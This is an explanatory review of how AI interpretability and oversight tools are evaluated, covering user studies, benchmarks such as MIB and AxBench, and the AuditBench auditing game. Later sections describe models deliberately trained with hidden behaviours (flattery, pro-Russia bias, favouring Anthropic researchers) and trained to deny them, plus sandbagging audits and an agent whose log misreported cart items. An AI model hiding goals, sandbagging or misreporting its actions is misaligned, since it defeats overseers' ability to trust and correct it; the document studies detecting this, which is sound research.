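# Testing AI interpretability and oversight tools: benchmarks and studies with intended users

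## Interpretability and oversight tools, their users, and three levels of test

Interpretability tools are programs that show a person something about how an artificial intelligence (AI) model arrives at its outputs. Oversight tools help a person judge what an AI system has produced or done, so that people can catch mistakes before they do harm. Both exist because engineers train modern AI models instead of writing their rules by hand. In training, an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model gives the right outputs on a large set of examples, and nobody can work out the resulting rule just by reading the numbers.

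A tool's intended user is the person or system its designers built it to help, such as a developer, an auditor, a clinician or someone supervising an AI agent. An explanation is any tool output meant to help this user understand why a model behaved as it did.

Researchers judge such tools mainly through benchmarks and user studies. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a computer can run and score without human participants. In a user study, people use the tool while researchers record what they understand, decide or do. Benchmarks are far more common, but a tool can score well on one without helping its users.

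### Four tools and the people they serve

A feature attribution map marks the parts of an input that contributed most to a model's output. On a photograph or scan, it looks like a heat map laid over the image, and many researchers call it a saliency map. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed such maps to 94 student and qualified radiographers, over X-rays of fingers, wrists, elbows and other parts of the arm. An AI model had already classified each examination as normal or abnormal. The radiographers, who are the intended users, first made a diagnosis unaided and then saw the map. They should then check whether the highlighted area is on a plausible part of the bone or an irrelevant part of the image, and keep or change their diagnosis accordingly.

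When a language model processes a text, it represents each token (a word or piece of a word) internally as a long list of numbers that mean little to a person individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller neural network that re-expresses this list as a combination of a few items from a large catalogue. Researchers call these items features and hope that each one stands for a single concept that a person could name.

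Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science or technology. The model represents each token as 768 numbers. The autoencoder has 6,144 features, only eight of which can be active on any one token, and it is trained to rebuild the 768 numbers from those eight as closely as possible. One of its features is active on sports statistics.

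The intended user is a practitioner debugging the classifier. They can rank the features by, for example, the share of each feature's activating articles that are about technology but that the model classified as business. They then read the examples, work out what the feature represents, and decide whether to fix the model or the data. In a pilot with five PhD students, the tool displayed only a snippet of each article, so the students sometimes could not tell whether the model or the "correct" label was wrong.

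A written critique is easier to explain. Suppose a chatbot writes a short billing program, and a second AI model reads it and notes that the loop on line 12 stops one item early, so the last customer never gets a bill. The intended user is whoever has to accept or reject the program. That person should go to line 12, check the complaint, and fix the loop if the complaint is correct. A critic can also report faults that don't exist, so the user has to be willing to dismiss the note.

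An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, such as clicking through websites or editing files. Its trace is the record of steps, reasoning and screenshots that it shows the person supervising it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied the trace of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. This trace contains a list of planned steps, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots taken at intervals. The supervisor has to find and correct any step that went wrong.

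*From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a user who found a fault by reading a coding agent's trace. He had asked the agent to compare two designs for a chat application and present the result. The trace showed him that the agent had finished its technical investigation, but errors had prevented it from assembling the findings into a web page. The remedy was to give the agent permission to write files.

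### From a faithful output to a better result

Any of these tools is useful only if its output is faithful, the user understands that output and then acts correctly on it, and the result is better than it would have been without the tool.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what drives the model's behaviour. An unfaithful heat map highlights the fracture when the model's verdict depends on something else in the picture. A trace can fail similarly by misreporting what the agent did. One participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had an agent order a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but only two had been added in the browser.

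A user understands an explanation when they can draw correct conclusions about the model from it, which requires more than finding it clear. A common check is forward simulation, in which someone predicts a model's output on a new input after seeing explanations. In counterfactual simulation, they predict how an edit to the input would change the output.

Acting correctly usually comes down to appropriate reliance: accepting an AI system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance. To score either one, researchers need a ground truth, the answer that they know to be correct. Rainey and colleagues took theirs from the consensus of three to five radiology reports per examination. By that standard their AI model was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, which made the study a fairly stern test of reliance. Feedback from the AI, which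 included both the map and a plain verdict with a confidence percentage, improved the participants' accuracy in general but not when the AI was wrong. (Among the students it also failed to help on X-rays that did show an abnormality.)

Uplift is how much better a user performs with the tool than the same user, or a comparable one, performs without it. People may behave differently merely because an explanation is on the screen. To rule this out, researchers can give some participants a placebo explanation, which is text or graphics that look like an explanation but carry no useful information.

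This chain is an idealisation, because a heat map could help a radiographer by accident if it highlighted a fracture that played no part in the model's prediction. But the radiographer could not rely on the map to help with the next X-ray, and anyone who used it to decide whether to trust the model would be misled.

The more common worry is that a faithful explanation won't help its user. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment with a model that estimated the prices of New York apartments. The model used a linear formula, which multiplies each characteristic of the apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Some participants saw the whole formula, which is a completely faithful explanation because the formula is the model.

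The researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had help from a model, and the fifth had none. The model used either two characteristics of the apartment (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, and its formula was either shown or hidden (a "black box"). The two-characteristic and eight-characteristic models gave the same rounded prediction for every test apartment but one, so the four groups with a model differed almost only in how it was presented.

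For each of twelve apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict (g), saw its actual prediction (m), and then gave their own estimate of the price (e). The difference |m − g| measures how badly a participant misjudged the model, and |m − e| measures how far their own estimate was from its prediction.

As the researchers had hoped, people who saw the two-characteristic formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. But they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-characteristic black box. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model.

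The twelfth apartment, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom and does not include the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

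The likely reason is information overload. In a later experiment, the researchers showed some participants a note that flagged the odd apartments as outliers, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. This suggests that people could follow the formula well enough but did not notice when an apartment was too unusual for it to give sensible answers. Forward simulation does not test whether people notice such cases, because predicting the model's output with a short formula on the screen is mostly arithmetic.

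The participants were members of the public who received $2.50 each, and an estate agent might well have noticed the bathrooms.

### Three levels of evaluation

Whether we can learn anything about estate agents from an experiment on the public depends on who takes part and what they have to do. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations into three levels by these two criteria.

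Functionally-grounded evaluation, which includes benchmarks, involves no people. The researcher chooses a formal property as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as how few characteristics a formula uses, and computes it. This requires computer time and effort to devise a good proxy, but no recruitment or ethics approval. Such a test can assess faithfulness if the proxy measures it, but it cannot observe understanding or action, for which a property like brevity is only a stand-in. In the apartment experiment, brevity was a good guide to whether people could predict the model but not to whether they would catch its mistake. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model in question. They also accept it for methods that are not yet mature and where experiments on people would be unethical.

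Human-grounded evaluation uses real people on simplified tasks. The participants can be laypeople, who are cheaper and easier to find than specialists. They might choose the better of two explanations, do forward simulation, or do a variant of counterfactual simulation in which they say what change to the input would produce a desired output. The apartment experiment belongs at this level, and its first round cost about $3,100 in payments to participants, plus design and ethics review. These tests mainly measure understanding. They can also measure decisions, as the apartment experiment did, but only the decisions of stand-ins on a task with little at stake.

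Application-grounded evaluation has the intended users do the real task, so it is the level that directly tests whether they act correctly and whether the result improves. For example, doctors might diagnose patients and be scored on the accuracy of their diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that an important baseline is how well explanations written by humans help other people do the same task, which is a demanding comparison. This level is also the most expensive, because experts are scarce and their time costs a lot. In AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), researchers who had run user studies on real-world uses said that the studies were time-consuming and that rigorous evaluation of this kind was hard.

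Researchers make compromises to reduce the expense. Doshi-Velez and Kim still count a study as application-grounded if experts do a shorter or partial version of the task, and the X-ray study is roughly of this type. Its participants were radiographers and radiography students, but they took part through an online survey, away from patients. Each saw three examinations because the researchers wanted the survey to take about fifteen minutes.

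Even a perfect application-grounded test does not by itself show why a tool works or fails. If doctors do no better with a heat map, researchers cannot tell from that result alone whether the map was unfaithful, confusing, or clear but ignored. If doctors do better, the map may still be unfaithful. The cheaper levels of test can help explain these results, so they remain useful even when researchers can afford an application-grounded test.

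Some newer tests don't fit neatly into one of the three levels. In an auditing game, an investigator tries to discover a behaviour that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. The investigator may be a professional auditor, which suggests the application-grounded level, but the fault is artificial, which is how the researchers know the correct answer. The investigator may also be another AI system, which uses the tool to reach a conclusion even though no people take part.

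Doshi-Velez and Kim advise that the claim should match the type of evaluation. Researchers can use a benchmark to show that a new method produces shorter formulas, but to show that the formulas help doctors, they need to test them with doctors, or at least with people doing something closely related.

### How often researchers test on people

Researchers rarely seem to test explainable AI methods on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of academic papers, for titles and abstracts with phrases such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". They found 18,254 papers. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation, such as "user feedback". The team read the 253, excluded 16 as off topic,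 and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their method on people in some form. That is 0.7% of the 18,254. In an account published by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, Suh said they had expected 30% or 40%.

The 0.7% is best treated as a lower bound. The team did not read the other 18,001 papers, so they counted a test on people only if the title or abstract matched their search terms. The search required "human", "user" or a close variant just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". It therefore missed "user study", which is what most researchers call such a test, and "participants". It would have missed an abstract reporting that forty radiologists read scans with and without heat maps. The 18,254 papers also include some that use explanations for scientific discovery and were never meant to help a separate user,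 although Suh and colleagues think these are a small minority.

Reviews with other search terms have turned up more. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), whose terms did include "user study" and "participant", analysed 97 papers. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) found 68 user studies of saliency maps alone, in 52 publications. In *Position*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, nearly five times the 128, but strongly criticised the quality of most of them. Dividing 607 by 18,254 gives 3.3%, a crude figure because the two teams drew on different pools of papers.

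Suh and colleagues cite two smaller reviews that found still higher shares. In one, a fifth of 300 papers from leading AI conferences had tested on users, and in the other, eight of 25 papers on a single branch of machine learning had. A third review, of 23 workshop papers, found none. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their own search missed nine tests in every ten, the true share would be only 7%. For papers that propose a tool, a share between 7% and 20% seems more plausible than their 0.7%, but it would still mean that most tools had not been tested on anyone.

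Tests on the intended users must be rarer still, since many of the 128 papers recruited college students. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) counted such tests in medical imaging. The review searched specifically for clinicians and questionnaires, which ought to favour papers with real users, but still excluded 90 papers at the full-text stage because no healthcare professional had evaluated the explanations. In the 51 studies it included, attribution maps often improved clinicians' opinion of the AI, but the effect on their decisions was less clear.

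## Benchmark tests that involve no users

When researchers propose a tool without testing it with users, their evidence is usually a benchmark score. Benchmarks are inexpensive, other teams can repeat them exactly, and they can reveal that a tool's output is false before a radiographer or an auditor spends time on it. Because no user judges whether the output helped, how much a score means depends on what the benchmark compares the output with.

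### Deleting inputs in the order a tool ranks them

Many benchmarks for attribution maps use a deletion test, which removes parts of an input in order, starting with those the map ranks as most important to the model's output. If the ranking is right, the model's confidence should drop quickly.

The computer records the model's confidence in its prediction on the complete input. It then blanks out the part that the tool ranks highest and runs the model again, repeating this down the ranking until nothing is left. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against the share of the input removed, and a lower score is better.

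Suppose a model is 90% confident that an X-ray shows a fracture. We divide the image into four regions, which tools A and B rank in different orders:

| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, tool A's order | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Confidence, tool B's order | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Each removal covers a quarter of the horizontal axis, so we average each pair of neighbouring values, add up the averages and multiply by 0.25. For tool A this gives 0.25 × (0.75 + 0.45 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.40. For tool B it gives 0.25 × (0.875 + 0.825 + 0.625 + 0.275) = 0.65. Both curves end at 0.10 because the whole image is gone by then. Tool A does better because the model depended heavily on the two regions that A ranked first, and hardly at all on B's first two.

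The test doesn't show how a radiographer would interpret either map. She might be unable to connect A's highlighted regions with any anatomy, or she might trust the diagnosis because the map is clear. If the model is wrong about the fracture, A's map explains the mistake more accurately, but the test doesn't show whether she would notice the mistake.

The test can also mislead because an X-ray with a grey square in it is unlike anything the model saw in training. The model's confidence may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the evidence is missing. Researchers can retrain the model on images with missing regions, but then they are testing a different model.

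An older check, which involves no deletion, comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image model's learned numbers with random ones and looked at whether the maps changed. The maps should change a great deal, because the scrambled model has lost what it learned. With some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, they hardly changed. These methods were mostly tracing the outlines of objects, which does not require anything the model learned. Such maps can look very convincing, so a study that only asked people whether they liked them could easily have missed the problem.

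### Planting an answer for the tool to find

Because nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary model's behaviour, researchers can test a tool on a model they have built whose behaviour they can explain. For example, they might train an image classifier on photographs in which a small symbol in the corner indicates the correct label, then check whether the tool highlights that corner.

The same approach works for circuits. A circuit is a set of components inside a model, and the connections between them, that together carry out a particular task. One well-studied task is completing a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom got to the park, Tom handed a ball to" with "Ann".

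For the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do a task using a circuit they had fixed in advance. Each tool ranked the model's connections by importance. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from that circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it, so a random ranking should score about 0.5.

The best tool scored 0.81 and random rankings averaged 0.44. Activation patching, a standard method, scored only 0.28. It replaces the signal on one connection with the signal from a different input and measures how much the answer changes. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its score may be low because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow. They also point out that testing connections one at a time can miss the combined effect of several.

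A tool that cannot find a planted circuit has a problem, but one that can may still fail on an ordinary model. Planted explanations tend to be tidier than whatever training produces by itself. (Researchers can also plant behaviours in place of circuits, as they did for AuditBench, where an AI agent has to find them.)

### Testing whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour

For ordinary models, MIB has a faithfulness score that doesn't require a planted answer. It covers four tasks: the sentence completion above, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The four language models are small by current standards, with the largest having 8 billion parameters.

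Every input comes with a counterfactual, a similar input that usually has a different answer. For the sentence about the park, the counterfactual could be a sentence in which Ann hands the ball to Tom. The test runs the model on the original sentence but replaces every signal outside the circuit with the corresponding signal from the counterfactual. If the circuit produces the answer, the model should still answer "Ann".

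Let m be how much more strongly the model favours "Ann" than "Tom". The faithfulness of the circuit is

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where "empty" means that the computer has replaced all the signals. Suppose the full model favours "Ann" by 3 points, the empty circuit favours "Tom" by 3 points (so m is −3), and the circuit we are testing favours "Ann" by 2.4. Then f = 5.4 / 6 = 0.9, and the circuit recovers 90% of the behaviour.

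Large circuits score well easily, since a circuit containing the whole model would score exactly 1. Mueller and colleagues therefore calculate f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plot the results as a curve that gives two scores. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, where higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, where 0 is perfect.

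The performance ratio and the distance can rank circuits differently. Some components push a model towards the wrong answer, and a circuit without them can favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This raises f above 1, which improves the performance ratio but makes the circuit a worse description of the model. The distance is the better score for a developer who wants to know why a model makes mistakes.

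The best tools on average were fast approximations of activation patching that estimate the effects of all connections together. On the sentence task, one of these had a distance between 0.01 and 0.04, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. On the harder set of science questions, the best distance for any tool was 0.18.

MIB also tests whether tools can find a single concept inside a model. Suppose a researcher thinks a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one, and a tool proposes where the model stores the carried one. MIB then runs the model on 17 + 25 but overwrites that location with the value it held when the model ran on 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the tool and the researcher are both right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

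Distributed alignment search did best at this. It uses the researcher's examples to learn where a concept is, and it trains on the same quantity that the benchmark scores. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons, the individual numbers inside the model that the features are supposed to improve on. When the concept was the answer to a multiple-choice question, the average scores across Llama 3.1's layers were 94% for distributed alignment search, 86% for neurons and 80% for autoencoder features.

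The corresponding scores for carrying the one were 54%, 47% and 38%, and every tool performed at chance with Gemma 2. Mueller and colleagues note that the models may not carry a one. A low score can therefore mean that the tool is bad or that the researcher was wrong about how the model works.

A tool can also score well without finding how the model usually does a task. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a case in which overwriting a location changed the answer as predicted, but only by activating a normally dormant route through the model.

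Other teams have since competed on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new methods for finding circuits. Most gains were modest. For example, averaging four existing methods reduced the distance on one multiple-choice test from 0.05 to 0.04. No method was best on every test. One method was at or near the top on the sentence task, but its distance on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for a simple baseline.

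The gains in finding concepts were larger, and harder to interpret. A team made distributed alignment search more flexible by letting it use curved as well as straight-line relationships between the model's internal numbers. Its average score for locating where Llama 3.1 represents a city's country rose from 58% to 70%. But Arad and colleagues warn that a tool this flexible may learn the concept itself and appear to find it in a model that doesn't contain it. The score could therefore rise without the tool becoming more faithful to the model.

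Even a perfect circuit would be hard for most people to use, because it is a list of connections between numbered components. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that a developer debugging a model needs something more legible than "layers 7 and 9 interact together". They want researchers to judge interpretability work by the decisions it makes possible, which a faithfulness score does not measure.

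### Labelling features and predicting where they fire

The features of a sparse autoencoder are supposed to be understandable to people, but they come without names, and there can be a million of them. Researchers therefore use language models to name the features and to score the names.

First, a program collects passages on which a feature is active, or "fires". A language model reads them and writes a label, such as "mentions of watermelons". A language model then uses the label to predict which of some new passages will make the feature fire. The score reflects how often the predictions are right. This is essentially forward simulation with a language model in place of a person, and it takes little enough computation to run on thousands of features.

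A high score does not show that the feature reflects anything the model has learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Heap and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders for trained transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) with autoencoders for transformers whose internal numbers were random. In several settings, the two groups of autoencoders received similar automatic scores.

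An autoencoder trained on a random network can still produce features that a language model labels easily, because the network receives real text. The word "watermelon", for example, still leaves a recognisable pattern in the network's internal numbers, and the autoencoder can devote a feature to that pattern. Saliency maps had a similar problem in 2018, and a similar remedy applies here. Running the same test on a randomised model shows how much of the score remains.

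The automatic score can also hide cases where a feature fails to fire on relevant text. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, studied how reliably a feature fires on text similar to what usually activates it. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a feature had fired and asked it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. They left out the features' labels so that a vague label could not make a good feature look bad.

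The method was applied to 2,061 features from an autoencoder for Gemma 2. Of these, 1,347 had an automatic label score of at least 0.9. Among those high-scoring features, 82 fired on half of the new passages or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

When generated passages failed to activate a feature, the fault was mostly in the feature, not in the language model's imitation of the feature's original examples. Human annotators compared passages with those examples without knowing where the passages came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it.

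Eighty-two out of 1,347 is only 6%, but the true share may be higher. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 features and dropped nearly four in five because they fired too rarely or often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. This filtering probably favoured simpler features.

Low sensitivity matters a lot to some users. Suppose someone supervising a chatbot uses a feature labelled "harmful requests" as an alarm. If the feature fires on only a fifth of harmful requests, the supervisor will miss the rest and won't be able to tell from the label. Low sensitivity would probably be acceptable to someone who only wants to browse what a model represents.

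Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as autoencoders got larger, although larger ones tend to get better automatic label scores and rebuild the model's internal numbers more accurately. Different benchmarks can therefore favor different autoencoders.

*SAEBench* (2025) combines eight kinds of test for autoencoders. Some are standard measures, such as automatic label scores and how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds the model's internal values. Another checks for "absorption", in which a general feature (mathematics, say) fails to activate because a more specific one (algebra) activates instead. Others are closer to practical uses, and test whether a few features are enough to detect a known concept, or whether switching features off makes a model lose a particular piece of knowledge or stop relying on a misleading clue.

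The main finding was that better scores on the standard measures did not reliably lead to better scores on the practical tests. Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest small sets of features inside larger ones, did slightly worse than other autoencoders on the standard measures but were much better at keeping different concepts apart.

### Comparing interpretability tools with prompting and fine-tuning

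An interpretability tool can beat all the others and still be worse than what a developer would do without one. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) included two of the obvious alternatives, prompting (giving the model written instructions) and fine-tuning (training it further on examples).

AxBench uses Gemma 2 models of two sizes and sets of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, another language model wrote passages that contained it and some trickier passages that used a related word in a different sense. The first task is to detect the concept, and the correct answers are known because each passage was written to include or omit it. As with planted circuits, the score is the probability that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it.

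The second task was steering, which means changing the model's internal numbers while it writes so that the concept appears in its response. The model also had to follow an ordinary instruction. Another language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. Any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0, so a response that includes the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0.

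These are the average results for the main methods:

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
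| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

LoReFT and LoRA are lightweight forms of fine-tuning that leave most of the model unchanged. Wu and colleagues designed a new method, ReFT-r1, for both tasks. Difference in means is a very simple method that subtracts the model's average internal state on passages without the concept from its average state on passages with it.

Prompting was clearly the best way to steer, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were far behind on both detection and steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, the autoencoders' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but their steering did not improve. The rise in detection suggests that the autoencoder often had a suitable feature but the automatic labels led to the wrong one being chosen.

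I would not read too much into the detection scores at the top of the table, because a program that only counts words, with no access to the model's internals, scored 0.914. Passages written by a language model to contain a concept evidently reveal it through their vocabulary, so this task is a weak test of whether a tool can read a model's internal state.

Steering is a harder test, but it is more relevant to some users than others. For a developer who wants a chatbot to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, prompting is the right comparison, and it works better. An auditor looking for a behaviour that nobody suspects can't write a prompt for it. Sparse autoencoders are meant to help with this by finding concepts that nobody has specified, but AxBench doesn't test that ability because it supplies every concept in advance.

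AxBench shows how cheap this kind of evidence is. Each generated passage cost less than $0.00006, so the roughly 108,000 passages for a set of 500 concepts would cost less than $7, plus the computer time to run the models. Payments to participants in the first round of the apartment-price experiment came to over 400 times as much.

Because the benchmark is public, other researchers could also check whether the sparse autoencoders had been tested fairly. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) argues that their low scores were partly due to the choice of features. Most features either activate on text about a concept or make the model write about it, and few do both. Using only features with a strong effect on the output nearly tripled the autoencoders' steering scores. In one of the two layers tested, they then scored highest among the methods that work on the model's internal numbers.

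In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where people tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each feature with the tag that best predicted when the feature fired. Steering with the best-matching features came close to LoRA fine-tuning on several of the websites, but it fell short of prompting.

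Part of this improvement probably came from easier concepts, since the LoRA score was from the original AxBench concepts and prompting also did better on the new ones. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the gap between steering and prompting in the ratings for including the concept had mostly closed, which easier concepts would not fully explain. I find this fairly convincing as a defence of the features, but not as a reason to steer with them. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering a form of controlled damage to the model and think it less useful in production.

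They also found that in several cases the judge, a language model, gave a response 0 for including the target concept even though the response was about that concept or something very close to it. In a small trial, Danish undergraduates generally gave higher scores than the judge on some of the ratings. The trial did not clearly show that the judge favoured one steering method over another, but it was too small to rule this out.

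## Tests in which an AI agent takes the user's place

Researchers can test whether a tool helps its user by giving it to an AI agent instead of recruiting people. They set the agent a task with a known answer, such as finding a fault in a model, and run the agent many times with the tool and many times without it. If the agent succeeds in 30% of runs without the tool and 45% with it, the tool's uplift is 15 percentage points.

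The result of such a test depends on whether the agent can understand the tool's output and act on it, which a faithfulness score doesn't measure. The agent also starts each run with no memory of the last, so it can search for the same fault afresh with each tool, which a person who has already found the fault can't do.

### Simulated users

The first simulated users were much simpler than today's agents. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, trained small machine-learning models to answer the questions that participants in a user study would face, such as whether another model's output would rise if a particular input feature increased. The simulated user received the input, that model's prediction and an explanation. It learned from examples with correct answers, then answered new questions. A high score meant the explanation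 contained the information needed for the task.

Chen and colleagues compared these scores with those of people given the same explanations. They recruited online workers for two tasks, 20 for each explanation, and took the human scores for a third task from an earlier study. The explanations in the table come from LIME and SHAP, popular methods that score how much each characteristic contributed to a prediction.

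| Task | Explanation | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| Predict the effect of increasing a characteristic | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Detect a fault in the training data | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |

The simulated users correctly indicated that LIME was the better choice for the second task and SHAP for the third, but they poorly predicted how much people would gain. On the second task, the simulated user gained 39 points from LIME while people gained 21, and some people never worked out how to use it.

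Chen and colleagues recommend using simulated users to choose which explanations to test on people. If a program can't extract the answer from an explanation after a thousand worked examples, a person probably can't either. But an explanation that works for a program may still fail with people, who, unlike a program, can be confused by a screen full of numbers.

### AuditBench

An agent that runs on a language model doesn't need training for each task, and it can decide when to use a tool, what to ask and when to stop, as a human user would. Auditing games are a natural test for such agents because the behaviours to be found are planted.

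Human teams played the earlier auditing games. In one from 2025, three of four teams discovered a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team that has learned the answer cannot play the same game again, and the games tend to be small. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) warns that its blind audit, with a single human team and ten models, cannot support statistical guarantees about detection. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues had AI agents play instead of people, including in the hidden-objective game.

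*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One model flatters its users, another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The models were also trained not to admit the behaviour when asked.

Each behaviour has four models. Two learned it from documents that describe it, and two from conversations that demonstrate it. Within each pair, one model is more resistant to confessing than the other.

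The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the model under investigation (the target). After writing 25,000 tokens, it has to submit ten guesses about the target's hidden behaviour, and a language model judges whether any of them is right. This allowance is generous, but it is the same for every tool.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 configurations, consisting of chat alone and chat plus each of 12 tools. They ran the investigator 16 times per target in each configuration, for 896 runs per configuration and 11,648 in total. That many runs would be impractical with human auditors.

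With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It gives the target fragments of ordinary text to continue, outside the chat format. A second language model writes up to 100 varied fragments at a time, and the agent reads what the target adds to each. The next two tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, also used a second model to write large numbers of prompts. None of the three needs access to the target's internal numbers.

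Sparse autoencoders need access to the target's internal state, and they added little on any type of target. The tool recorded that state on 50 general prompts and gave the agent the labels of the most active features, after filtering out those that looked like noise. It helped in some cases. For example, the agent with chat alone found one target's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it saw features about AI governance, asked the target about policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. Three other tools did better on the same target, with 14 or 15 successes each.

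Results differed widely between targets. On the less resistant models that had learned from documents, the agent averaged 46.9% with the five tools that read or alter a model's internals, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. These tools made almost no difference on the less resistant models that had learned from conversations. On the more resistant models of both kinds, the agent scored nearly 4 points lower with them than with chat alone. For the 14 hardest targets, nine of the 12 tools scored below chat alone, and the best beat it by only 2.1 points.

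Most of the winning tool's success came from the models trained on documents, where it reached 87% and 83%. Their training was similar to continuing a piece of text, so these scores may reflect how the researchers planted the behaviour more than how good the tool is. A different tool might do better on unwanted behaviour that arose by accident in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their planted behaviours may be easier to find, since brief, narrow training changes only a small part of a model.

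Planting can also go wrong in more mundane ways. The team checked 11,060 transcripts from an earlier round and found that in a fifth of them, the target had finished its reply and then invented the user's next message. They traced this to a mistake in the training data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments.

### Good evidence that did not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. In one test, a language model that knew the hidden behaviour read each piece of tool output and judged whether it was strong evidence for that behaviour. In another, a language model read all of a tool's output at once and made ten guesses. Some tools that did well on such tests did little or nothing to help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

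When the agent had to write its own text fragments for the target to continue, in two thirds of runs it never used the tool, and its overall success rate of roughly 35% was no better than with chat alone. When a second model wrote the fragments, the success rate was roughly 58%. Both versions give the same basic access to the target, so the difference came from how much work the tool left to its user.

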